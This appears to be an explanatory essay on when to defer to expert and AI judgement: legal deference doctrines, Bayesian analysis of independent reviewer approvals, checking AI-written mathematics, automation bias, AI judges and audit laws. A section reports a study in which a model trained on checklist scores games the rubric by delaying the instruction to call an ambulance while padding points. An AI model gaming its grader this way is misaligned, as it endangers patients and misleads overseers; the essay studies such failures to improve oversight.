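In 1984 the Court adopted a much stronger form of deference in *Chevron*, a case about what counted as a "stationary source" of air pollution. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was permissible, judges had to accept that reading, even if they would have read the statute differently. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, admitted during the Court's deliberations that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency".

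The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now use their own judgement about what a statute means. They may still consider an agency's reading, as in *Skidmore*, and the Court said such a reading may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Judges still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, because federal law requires it.

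*Skidmore* resembles Lackey's view, and *Chevron* resembled pre-emption within the limits of what a statute could permissibly mean. The resemblance is not exact, because the Court had come to justify *Chevron* by presuming that Congress wanted agencies to settle ambiguities, which is a claim about who has the right to decide as well as who knows more. In 2024 the Court rejected that presumption and added that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. The majority was therefore asking who was better at the particular question, and the director can do the same. She should give great weight to the clinicians' count of wrong doses and much less to their opinion about what "fit for clinical use" ought to mean.

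A reader needs some ability to judge reasoning to use *Skidmore*. Judges read arguments for a living, but an administrator with no medical training may be unable to tell whether a report's medical reasoning is valid. She can still see whether the report is thorough and whether its conclusions match the reviewer's earlier ones.

Caputo's proposal, deference to audit, is meant for readers in her position. It concerns American courts that review decisions agencies make with AI's help, such as whether to grant someone disability benefits. A judge would review how the agency had audited the system rather than whether the AI-assisted reasoning was correct. She would ask whether the agency had documented the system, tested how well it worked and how it failed, monitored it, logged the changes, and had someone independent verify that it met the auditing standards. If so, she would presume that the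 technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not just by asserting that AI can't be trusted. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audit.

The presumption can be no more reliable than the audits behind it. Caputo accepts that a court could confirm that an agency had followed the prescribed steps, but not that its documents were accurate or the steps adequate. Somebody else has to check those things, and he notes that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Suppose an audit is mostly paperwork, so that 70% of faulty systems pass it along with 90% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, passing lowers a 20% chance of a serious fault only to about 16%. A judge who presumed that such a system was reasonable would be giving the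 audit far too much weight.

The proposal is still a good model for dividing the burden of proof. The hospital could accept the vendor's accuracy figures provisionally once an outside team had confirmed them by the hospital's own standard. After that, a doctor who objected would need to point to a specific problem, as the ward's two notes do, rather than express general unease about AI.

### Why three approvals may count as one

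Requiring more approvals can reduce the 5.3% chance of a serious fault that remains after one. If three teams work independently and all approve, the chance falls to about 0.3%, because on average only 1.6 of the 200 faulty systems would get past all three, compared with about 583 of the 800 sound ones. But if two of the teams simply read the first team's report and endorse it, they approve whatever it approved, and the chance stays at 5.3%.

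Goldman warns against judging a claim by counting the experts who accept it. His example is a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. They are as reliable as he is, since they hold the same opinions, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

Goldman proves the point by comparing how likely the evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. One team's approval is 4.5 times as likely when the system is sound as when it is faulty (0.9 divided by 0.2). A second team's approval multiplies this by

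P(second approves, given that the first approved and the system is sound) / P(second approves, given that the first approved and the system is faulty)

If the teams work independently, this ratio is also 4.5. If the second team always copies, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the second approval changes nothing. A reviewer who goes along with the first verdict only 80% or 40% of the time is just as uninformative if she is equally likely to do so whether the verdict is right or wrong. Goldman calls her a non-discriminating reflector.

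A second reviewer's agreement can be evidence even if she doesn't start from scratch. Goldman describes someone who listens to the first expert's reasons, thinks of objections the first expert never considered, and agrees only after finding that they fail. Her agreement is evidence because she might have caught a mistake. The director should therefore ask a second reviewer what she did to look for mistakes in the first one's judgment. For instance, METR judged the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its agreement with OpenAI on those scores was weaker evidence than a separate measurement would have been.

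Even teams that never speak to one another can miss the same faults. Suppose one faulty system in ten has a fault that no clinician could find by comparing notes with recordings, perhaps because it appears only after the software files the note. Each team still catches 80% of faulty systems overall. After three separate approvals, the chance that the system is faulty is about 3.4%, more than ten times the 0.3% it would be if the teams' errors were fully independent.

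The philosopher Jack Wright points out that when people call experts independent, they may mean that the experts make up their own minds or that they bring different perspectives. He argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely by producing a wider range of criticism. Three cardiologists who work in separate rooms are independent only in the first sense. The director might do better to replace one with a pharmacist and another with an engineer who follows a note through the hospital's records.

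The table gives the chance of a serious fault in each case, always starting from 20%.

| What the director has | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| One approval | 5.3% |
| One approval from a team that approves a quarter of systems regardless | 9.8% |
| Three independent approvals | 0.3% |
| Three approvals, two of them copied | 5.3% |
| Three separate approvals, when no clinician could find one fault in ten | 3.4% |
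| One approval and one independent rejection | 31% |
| Two independent approvals and one independent rejection | 9% |
| Three independent approvals and one independent rejection | 2% |
| Three approvals, two of them copied, and one independent rejection | 31% |

The last two rows have the same vote, three to one in favour, but very different answers. Goldman concludes that a smaller group may deserve more belief than a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. He says a novice would have no reason to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

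### Coady's defence of counting

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman has shown why. He argues that an opinion which depends on someone else's can still add support, that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority.

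One reason to side with Coady is that people who copy an opinion have usually chosen whom to copy. Suppose one team approves the system and another rejects it, which leaves a 31% chance of a serious fault. A third clinician hasn't read the notes, but she has worked with both teams and knows how careful they are. If people in her position back the right team 70% of the time, and she backs the team that approved, the chance of a fault drops to about 16%, so her opinion is useful to the director.

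Goldman could reply that this clinician is not a non-discriminating reflector, because she is more likely to back a team when it is right. His formula would then give her opinion some weight, and the arithmetic above is that formula applied to her. So the example doesn't refute the proof, but it does show that people can easily apply the warning too widely, by dismissing anyone who has not examined the evidence herself. A layperson who learns that most doctors accept a finding because they trust the few who studied it has some reason to believe the finding, provided that doctors are good at choosing whom to trust.

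Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, drawing on economists' work on information cascades. A cascade begins when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. For example, one hospital tests a system carefully and buys it. A second gets mixed results in its own test but sees that the first bought the system, so it buys too. By the tenth hospital, everyone may be ignoring their own results because they assume nine others can't all be wrong. Each decision is sensible, but the ten purchases provide little more information than the first one or two. A vendor's list of satisfied customers may have grown this way, so the director could ask a few of them what their own tests found.

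Barnett's test in *Belief dependence* (2019) is whether, before hearing the verdicts, one should have expected the experts to agree. The test does not require tracing who copied whom. If their agreement was certain in advance, two opinions or 20 count for no more than one. The director can apply this test before she hires a second team. If she already knows that two clinicians trained under the same professor and grade everything alike, paying for both would be a waste, however honestly each works.

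### What to check when reviewers disagree

The vendor's clinicians found six serious errors in the 300 drafts, and the team at the other hospital found 19. Watson doubts that the public is equipped to settle disputes between experts, and the director, as an administrator, would struggle to say which team was right. But the teams may disagree less than their totals suggest. Before she compares their credentials, she should ask both teams which notes they marked, and find out whether they answered the same question, saw the same evidence and used the same threshold.

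When reviewers disagree, the director should first check whether they answered the same question, because people who answer different questions can both be right. Ten days after Britain's vaccine committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, the country's chief medical officers recommended it, because they also considered the schooling that children would lose to outbreaks. Experts may not mention that they are answering different questions, or even notice it. *What Do Experts Know*, an essay written early in the pandemic, warns that what people offer as expert opinion often includes elements from outside the expert's field, such as values. Two reviewers who both say "unsafe" may have different harms in mind, so the director should ask each to state the claim in a form that the other could check.

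Suppose the six notes that the vendor's team marked are also on the other team's list, which leaves 13 in dispute. In five of those 13, the draft left out something the patient mentioned, such as sleeping downstairs. The vendor's team had been asked to look for false statements and did not count omissions, so the teams do not disagree about those five notes.

Next the director compares the evidence each team had. Four of the remaining eight drafts give unusually high doses, which the other team marked as mistakes. That team had only the drafts, while the vendor's team had the recordings, in which the patients confirm that they take those doses. Because the vendor's team had better evidence, the director can accept its answer without deciding which clinicians are more skilled. With AI models, she would also check that both groups had the same version, safeguards and budget.

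Then she compares thresholds. In three notes the draft softened what the patient said, as the "chest discomfort" draft did. Both teams noticed the change, but only one called it serious. The hospital's board has to decide whether such changes are serious, and both teams can then apply its decision. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed in the same way, because they came from applying three scoring rules to one set of results.

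The teams really disagree about only one of the 13 notes. The system made between six and 15 serious errors, depending on who is right about that note and whether the board counts omissions and softened symptoms. If it does, someone will have to mark the doctors' own notes again, because the earlier count of nine serious errors used the narrower definition.

Choosing between the teams by their credentials would have been a mistake here, because the director would have accepted either a count that ignored omissions or one that included four correct doses. People are often tempted to compare credentials first because a title is easier to look up than a scoring rule.

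Sometimes a real disagreement survives all three checks. Pre-emption then gives her no guidance, as Lackey observes, because each verdict is supposed to replace her other reasons and the two verdicts contradict each other. She has to weigh them by considering each team's skill and independence. Their records on the kind of question in dispute matter more than their general reputations. If they disagree about heart symptoms, she would learn more by testing both teams on notes with planted errors of that kind than by reading their lists of publications. Low agreement between clinicians on such notes would suggest that neither team deserves much confidence about them.

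Opposing verdicts may not cancel out. With the rates assumed earlier, one approval and one rejection leave a 31% chance of a serious fault, up from the 20% she started with. The rejection counts for more because these teams rarely flag a sound system but miss a fifth of the faulty ones. If the teams raised many false alarms, the approval would count for more.

She could pay for a third independent team. Its approval would lower the chance to 9%, just under the 10% limit, and its rejection would raise it to 78%. This works only if she counts every verdict. If she kept hiring teams until she had two approvals and ignored the rejections, she would be like a vendor shopping for a friendly reviewer.

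If she can't wait for a third team, she can act on the findings both teams share. If they disagree only about interpreted consultations, she could use the system for the ordinary ones and let doctors type the interpreted notes themselves until someone has checked a few hundred more.

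## Reviewing systems that outperform the reviewer

The clinicians who marked the draft notes could have written good notes themselves. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that listens to a breathless patient and estimates whether she has heart failure. The hospital checks a year of the system's and the clinicians' estimates against later heart scans, and finds that the system was right about 95% of patients and the clinicians about 90%. Epistemic authority is comparative, so the system now has it on this question, even though the clinicians know as much medicine as before. By the same track-record argument that led the director to accept the clinicians' verdicts, the clinicians should now accept the system's.

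Reviewers whom a system outperforms on some questions keep their authority on others, such as whether a draft left out something important. But a reviewer who is better than one system may be worse than its successor within a year. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI gave an arithmetic test to children aged nine to 12, who scored 60%, and to its own model, which scored 55%. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said in 2026 that AI systems had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher.

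### Finding an answer and checking it

A reviewer can review a system that outperforms them when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 works. Checking is about as hard as answering when the reviewer would have to redo the work, for example to confirm that a long summary left out nothing important.

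A reviewer can also check some hard predictions by waiting for the outcome, as with an astronomer's eclipse forecast. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients. The records show who died or had complications, so a reviewer can test the calculator's predictions without being able to make better ones.

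Where there is no such outcome, developers often use experts' opinions as the answer key. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a system for detecting eye disease that researchers tested against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Testing against such a key cannot show that a system has become more accurate than the experts. If the key is correct on 95% of images and a system is correct on 98%, with unrelated mistakes, the system would match the key on only about 93% of images. A system that copied the experts, including their mistakes, would match the key on every image but be correct on only 95%.

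A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve the result if her disagreement leads to a further check instead of overriding the system. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 heart-failure estimates wrong. A clinician disputes 30 of those and 80 correct ones, and accepts the rest, so she is right 90% of the time. If her opinion overrode the system's, the hospital would end up with 100 wrong answers. If the hospital instead ordered a scan for each of the 110 disputed patients, and the scans were reliable, only 20 wrong answers would remain.

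### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be a good field for checking a system that outperforms its reviewers, because a proof is meant to let readers verify each step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Human readers had to check the rest.

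OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because the figure covers only problems people had already found. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean.

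Some readers could not follow the work well enough to look for errors. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who opened the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He could not follow it and said he would have rejected it as a journal referee. This is a good reason not to rely on the paper yet, but weak evidence that the result is false, since he may have been unable to tell bad writing from unfamiliar mathematics. Lee also showed one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which dismissed it as a serious hallucination. If the unreleased model is much stronger than Sol, Sol may have had the same difficulty as her colleague.

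A Lean check removes most of this difficulty, but it proves only the statement written in the code. Someone still has to confirm that the code states the problem mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader could accept the result even though no machine has checked the paper's explanation.

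OpenAI gave outside experts a larger role in its next announcement, on 26 October. One result, if correct, disproves a widely used assumption about how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. Three specialists agreed to examine it, including two who had helped to formulate the assumption in 1999, and at their request OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version at once, according to Inc. Russia. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof of another result, in quantum physics, because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct". The three specialists have an easier job than the physicists because they can rely on Lean to check the steps and concentrate on what the statement means. Outsiders can also catch the specialists' mistakes because the proof is public, but they have to trust the physicists' judgment.

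These experts can correct a confident developer even if they couldn't find such a proof themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after specialists commented, the company said at least five were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong.

### AI papers on the researchers' own questions

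Nobody can write a program that checks whether a research paper is worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes how agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

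This suggests that a system can do the checkable part of research well without yet doing the rest to an expert's satisfaction. The evidence is thin because it comes from two papers, and the judges may have preferred their own approach. But they had thought about these questions longer than almost anyone, so they were well placed to notice when a result answered an easier question than the one they had asked.

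### Accepting bad advice

Experts also make worse judgements when a system advises them badly, an effect called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers told them was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

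Explanations from an AI model may not help reviewers much. In another 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with breathing problems. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

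These experiments do not show that experts should ignore good systems, since Jabbour's clinicians improved by about three points with an unbiased model. But a hospital that says "a doctor reviews every estimate" is promising less than it seems, because the doctor may approve an estimate because the system made it. Counting how often doctors disagree with the system does not show whether they are reviewing it carefully, since a low count could mean that the system is excellent or that the doctors have stopped checking.

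Reviewing is harder when the system can argue for its answers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and had nearly three times the effect of professional canvassers when asking for donations of real money. The experiments measured whether people changed their minds, so they do not show that an expert reviewer would accept a false claim in her own field. But they are a reason to be wary of judging a system's answer by how convincing its reasons sound. A clinician, for example, would do better to write down her own opinion before she sees the system's estimate or hears its argument.

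### AI judges and the experts behind them

People also cannot read everything that AI systems write. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to read most of the messages for the same reason. Developers increasingly rely on AI judges, models that grade another system's output by written criteria. Experts write the criteria and label some examples, and the developer measures how often the judge's output matches their labels.

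Goldfarb and colleagues tested how much experts contribute to an automated judge of the sources that chatbots cite. Their company, Forum AI, built the judge by giving the coding agent Claude Code standards that the company's experts had developed. They also asked Claude Code and a rival agent, Codex, to write their own standards from a short description and unlabelled examples. On identifying bad sources, agreement with the experts (measured by kappa) was 0.79 with the experts' standards, 0.30 with Codex's, and 0.03 with Claude Code's, which is no better than chance.

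The gap is large, but the agents that worked alone had never seen Forum AI's definition of a bad source, which included commercial content and outlets writing outside their field, and they may have had reasonable standards of their own. The company acknowledges that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets. Even the judge with the experts' standards did much worse at ranking whole answers by source quality, with a correlation of 0.37.

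An AI judge, like a human grader, can agree with experts on most cases and still miss the most serious failures. Suppose five notes in 100 are unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five others agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues found a similar problem in children's medicine. Their AI judges roughly tracked physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a simple pass or fail, the same judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Another evaluation tested eight judge designs on clinical notes and found that they were good at noticing false additions but little better than chance at noticing that a fact had been removed.

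A hospital should therefore ask how often the AI judge catches each kind of error, and which version of the judge produced the figures. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. Many developers could not answer these questions. Of 49 health-care studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judges.

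### Judges that choose or train the system

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge needs further evidence once a developer uses its scores to improve a system, because the developer then favours versions whose errors the judge misses. Suppose the old version of a vendor's software makes ten dose errors and ten serious omissions in every 1,000 notes, and the new version makes two dose errors and 25 serious omissions. A judge that catches 90% of dose errors and 10% of omissions would report about ten errors for the old version and four for the new one. The vendor would release the new version in good faith, even though it makes 27 errors and the old one makes 20.

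Training on the scores can have the same effect. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a model earned points for each item on a list of good medical advice. It could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

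A judge's earlier agreement with clinicians cannot rule this out, because it was measured on outputs that nobody had yet adapted to the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to compare the changed system directly with the version it would replace, on cases not used in its development and against a standard for success set beforehand. The assessors should have had no role in building the judge, and should not know its scores or which version wrote each answer. These requirements are proposals, and many of the studies behind them are preprints, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact size of the effects. Using a judge from another company is a weaker safeguard, since models from different companies can overlook the same errors.

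### Lange's case for deferring to AI

Lange asks when people should believe an AI system over human experts. He thinks some systems could count as epistemic authorities, even without beliefs or any intention to inform anyone, because authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know. A system that works in a narrow field and makes fewer mistakes than specialists can give a layperson much of what a specialist can.

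He finds pre-emption more dangerous with AI than with human experts. Users who know a system's excellent record may assume it has already considered what they know. They may also depend on it for so much of their information that they never see evidence of its errors. And while a doctor can usually reconstruct a colleague's reasoning, she may get only an answer from a system, so if she sets her own reasons aside she has none left.

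Lange therefore prefers the total-evidence view, with strong deference as the default and the same exceptions that apply to human reviewers. He thinks these exceptions give a reason for human oversight that does not depend on ethics or politics, because somebody has to notice when the system is working outside its field or has missed something.

Lange's argument for human control works as long as people can notice what a system has overlooked. As systems improve, fewer experts will be reliable enough for their disagreement to count as an exception, and it will less often be plausible that a doctor knows a fact the system has missed. The argument therefore gets weaker as the systems become more influential. Lange also hopes that the exceptions will keep experts in practice, but a rule that doctors should stay alert does not give them practice. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues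 suggests how their skill might fade. At four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The researchers did not assign the patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

Opacity is also a less general problem than Lange's examples suggest. The Lean proofs set out every step for a machine to check, even when a mathematician can't see the idea behind them. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet his conditions, but that narrow medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical trials are among those that come close.

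### The authority that human reviewers keep

Experts can still set criteria for systems that outperform them. Forum AI's judge needed its experts' standards, and the specialists examining OpenAI's algorithm can say whether the formal statement is the one their field has used since 1999. But experts base their criteria on failures they know, and a system that works differently may fail in ways they have not seen. So they should read some outputs without a checklist, including some the judge passed, and revise the criteria when they find new kinds of failure.

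Reviewers can also keep using checks that do not require them to be better than the system. They can compare predictions with outcomes, plant errors and see whether the judge finds them, and look for a simpler question with a known answer. These checks give a reviewer less authority than she would need to say that the system is right, and she should not let a client confuse the two. If she checked 200 of a system's diagnoses against scans, she can report the error rate, but she should not add that she found the other diagnoses reasonable, because the system may be the better judge of those.

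People can take responsibility for work they could not have produced. When OpenAI published an earlier set of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, its staff said that the model had generated the mathematical arguments but that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Such a promise is more useful when the people making it also say how they checked the work. If a doctor approves an estimate she had no means of testing, her signature tells the patient whom to complain to but gives him no further reason to believe the estimate.

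For the heart-failure feature, the director could have each clinician record an opinion before seeing the system's estimate and order a scan when the two differ. She could also scan a random sample of the patients on whom they agree, because otherwise nobody would find the cases where both are wrong.

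## Holding reviewers to account

The scans will sometimes show that the system and the clinicians both misjudged a patient. The medical director will want to know why, and the patient may want compensation. If the clinicians wrote only that the heart-failure feature "performs well", nobody can tell whether they were careless or unlucky.

### What reviewers owe the people who rely on them

When reviewers publish their method, others can repeat it. If the clinicians list the notes they marked, another team can read the same notes and see exactly where it disagrees. If they also give their reasons, readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the findings. For example, an administrator without medical training could notice that a report recommends the system for children even though the reviewers read no children's notes.

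When reviewers sign their reports, readers can look up their records. An organisation's name is less useful, because its staff change and its best-known experts may not have done the work. Since 2017, American accounting firms have had to file the name of the partner in charge of each listed company's audit, so investors can see which other audits that partner has led. But naming reviewers can expose them to harassment, so someone who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons might reasonably give her name only to a regulator.

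Reviewers also owe their readers dated corrections that state what changed and which conclusions it affects. Otherwise a hospital could go on relying on a figure that the reviewer no longer accepts. People who notice a mistake need somewhere to report it, and someone other than the reviewer should handle the complaint. If that person publishes the number of complaints and their outcomes, outsiders can check whether complaints are taken seriously.

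Liability gives a reviewer a financial reason to take care. A lawsuit can also force her to produce working notes that she left out of her report, though usually only after someone has been hurt.

### Contracts, accreditation and statutes

Under a contract, a reviewer answers mainly to whoever hired her. The three clinicians the vendor hired had no contract with the hospital, so the hospital might have no claim against them if their summary was careless. In 1931 New York's highest court considered a similar case, in which a lender had relied on accounts that an importer's auditors had certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let the lender sue for ordinary negligence, because auditors could then face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts elsewhere have set different limits on who can sue. A hospital can avoid the problem by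 hiring its own reviewers, or by insisting that the vendor's contract entitle the hospital to rely on the report.

Accreditation adds a body that can take away a reviewer's right to do the work. The EU uses it for many products, with member states designating independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check whether a product meets the rules. The EU's AI Act gives these bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

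A scandal over breast implants showed the limits of this arrangement. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, repeatedly approved the quality system of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse while the company was filling many of its implants with industrial silicone and hiding the evidence before announced inspections. The fraud came to light in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the rules then in force did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits or test devices, but did require them to act on any evidence that something was wrong. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud was exposed, a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

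A statute can make a reviewer accountable to people who have no contract with her, but whether it does depends on who receives the report and who can act on it.

### Five sets of rules

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers with SB 315, signed in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each yearly audit report must list the people who worked on it, describe their method and the information they saw, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

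The developer makes the redactions itself, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides unfavorable information may have only the company's description of what it removed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so members of the public can't sue under it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size.

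California passed two laws on reviewers of AI systems in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with a state agency from 2029. The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access, and include a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. They must also explain to the agency the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, which could help a client who wants to know a reviewer's track record.

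Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. But the audit report goes to the company under audit, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The law also does not protect outside reviewers from the companies they audit, although it prohibits an auditor from punishing employees who report it.

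California's other law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to develop a way of designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. To be designated, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Designated organisations will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, their funding and any changes to their governance. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards, but the final law does not. Companies do not have to hire a designated organisation.

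The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A signatory may go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found nobody suitable. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of outside evaluators in its report to the EU's AI Office.

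The White House accord asks its signatories for an outside auditor or evaluator, internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and a board committee that receives the reports. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord does allow that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

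| Rules | Must a developer hire a reviewer? | Who receives the findings? | Who can enforce the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted report | The attorney general |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | The company under audit | A state agency, which can remove the auditor |
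| California SB 813 | No | The law does not say; designated organisations report yearly on their own methods | A state agency, which can end a designation |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| White House accord | Yes, for signatories | A committee of the company's board | Nobody, by law |

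Illinois requires audits but keeps no register of auditors, while California will have a register but does not require the largest developers to hire anyone on it. A developer that operates in both states could help fill this gap by choosing an auditor from California's register for its Illinois audit.

### New York's hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who screen job candidates with certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

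For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers with the help of 155 student investigators and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the employers that posted nothing may have broken the law, but others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't count. The city's rules mainly cover tools that outweigh or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider therefore can't tell which employers broke the law and which had nothing to report.

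The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but this is poor evidence that job applicants were satisfied, because most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the department.

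Illinois avoids part of this problem, because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. A state official could list the companies that owe a report and notice which reports are missing. But the New York evidence is about whether employers published anything, and we can learn little from it about the quality of the audits.

### Inspecting the auditors

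Financial auditing has better evidence on quality. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the working papers for a selection of audits and record cases where a firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. They found such cases in 34% of the audits they inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest American firms was lower, at 20% in 2024.

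Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Missing evidence also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, these auditors were licensed, had long-established standards, and knew an inspector might read their files. AI auditors have neither the standards nor the inspectors, so we shouldn't assume they do better.

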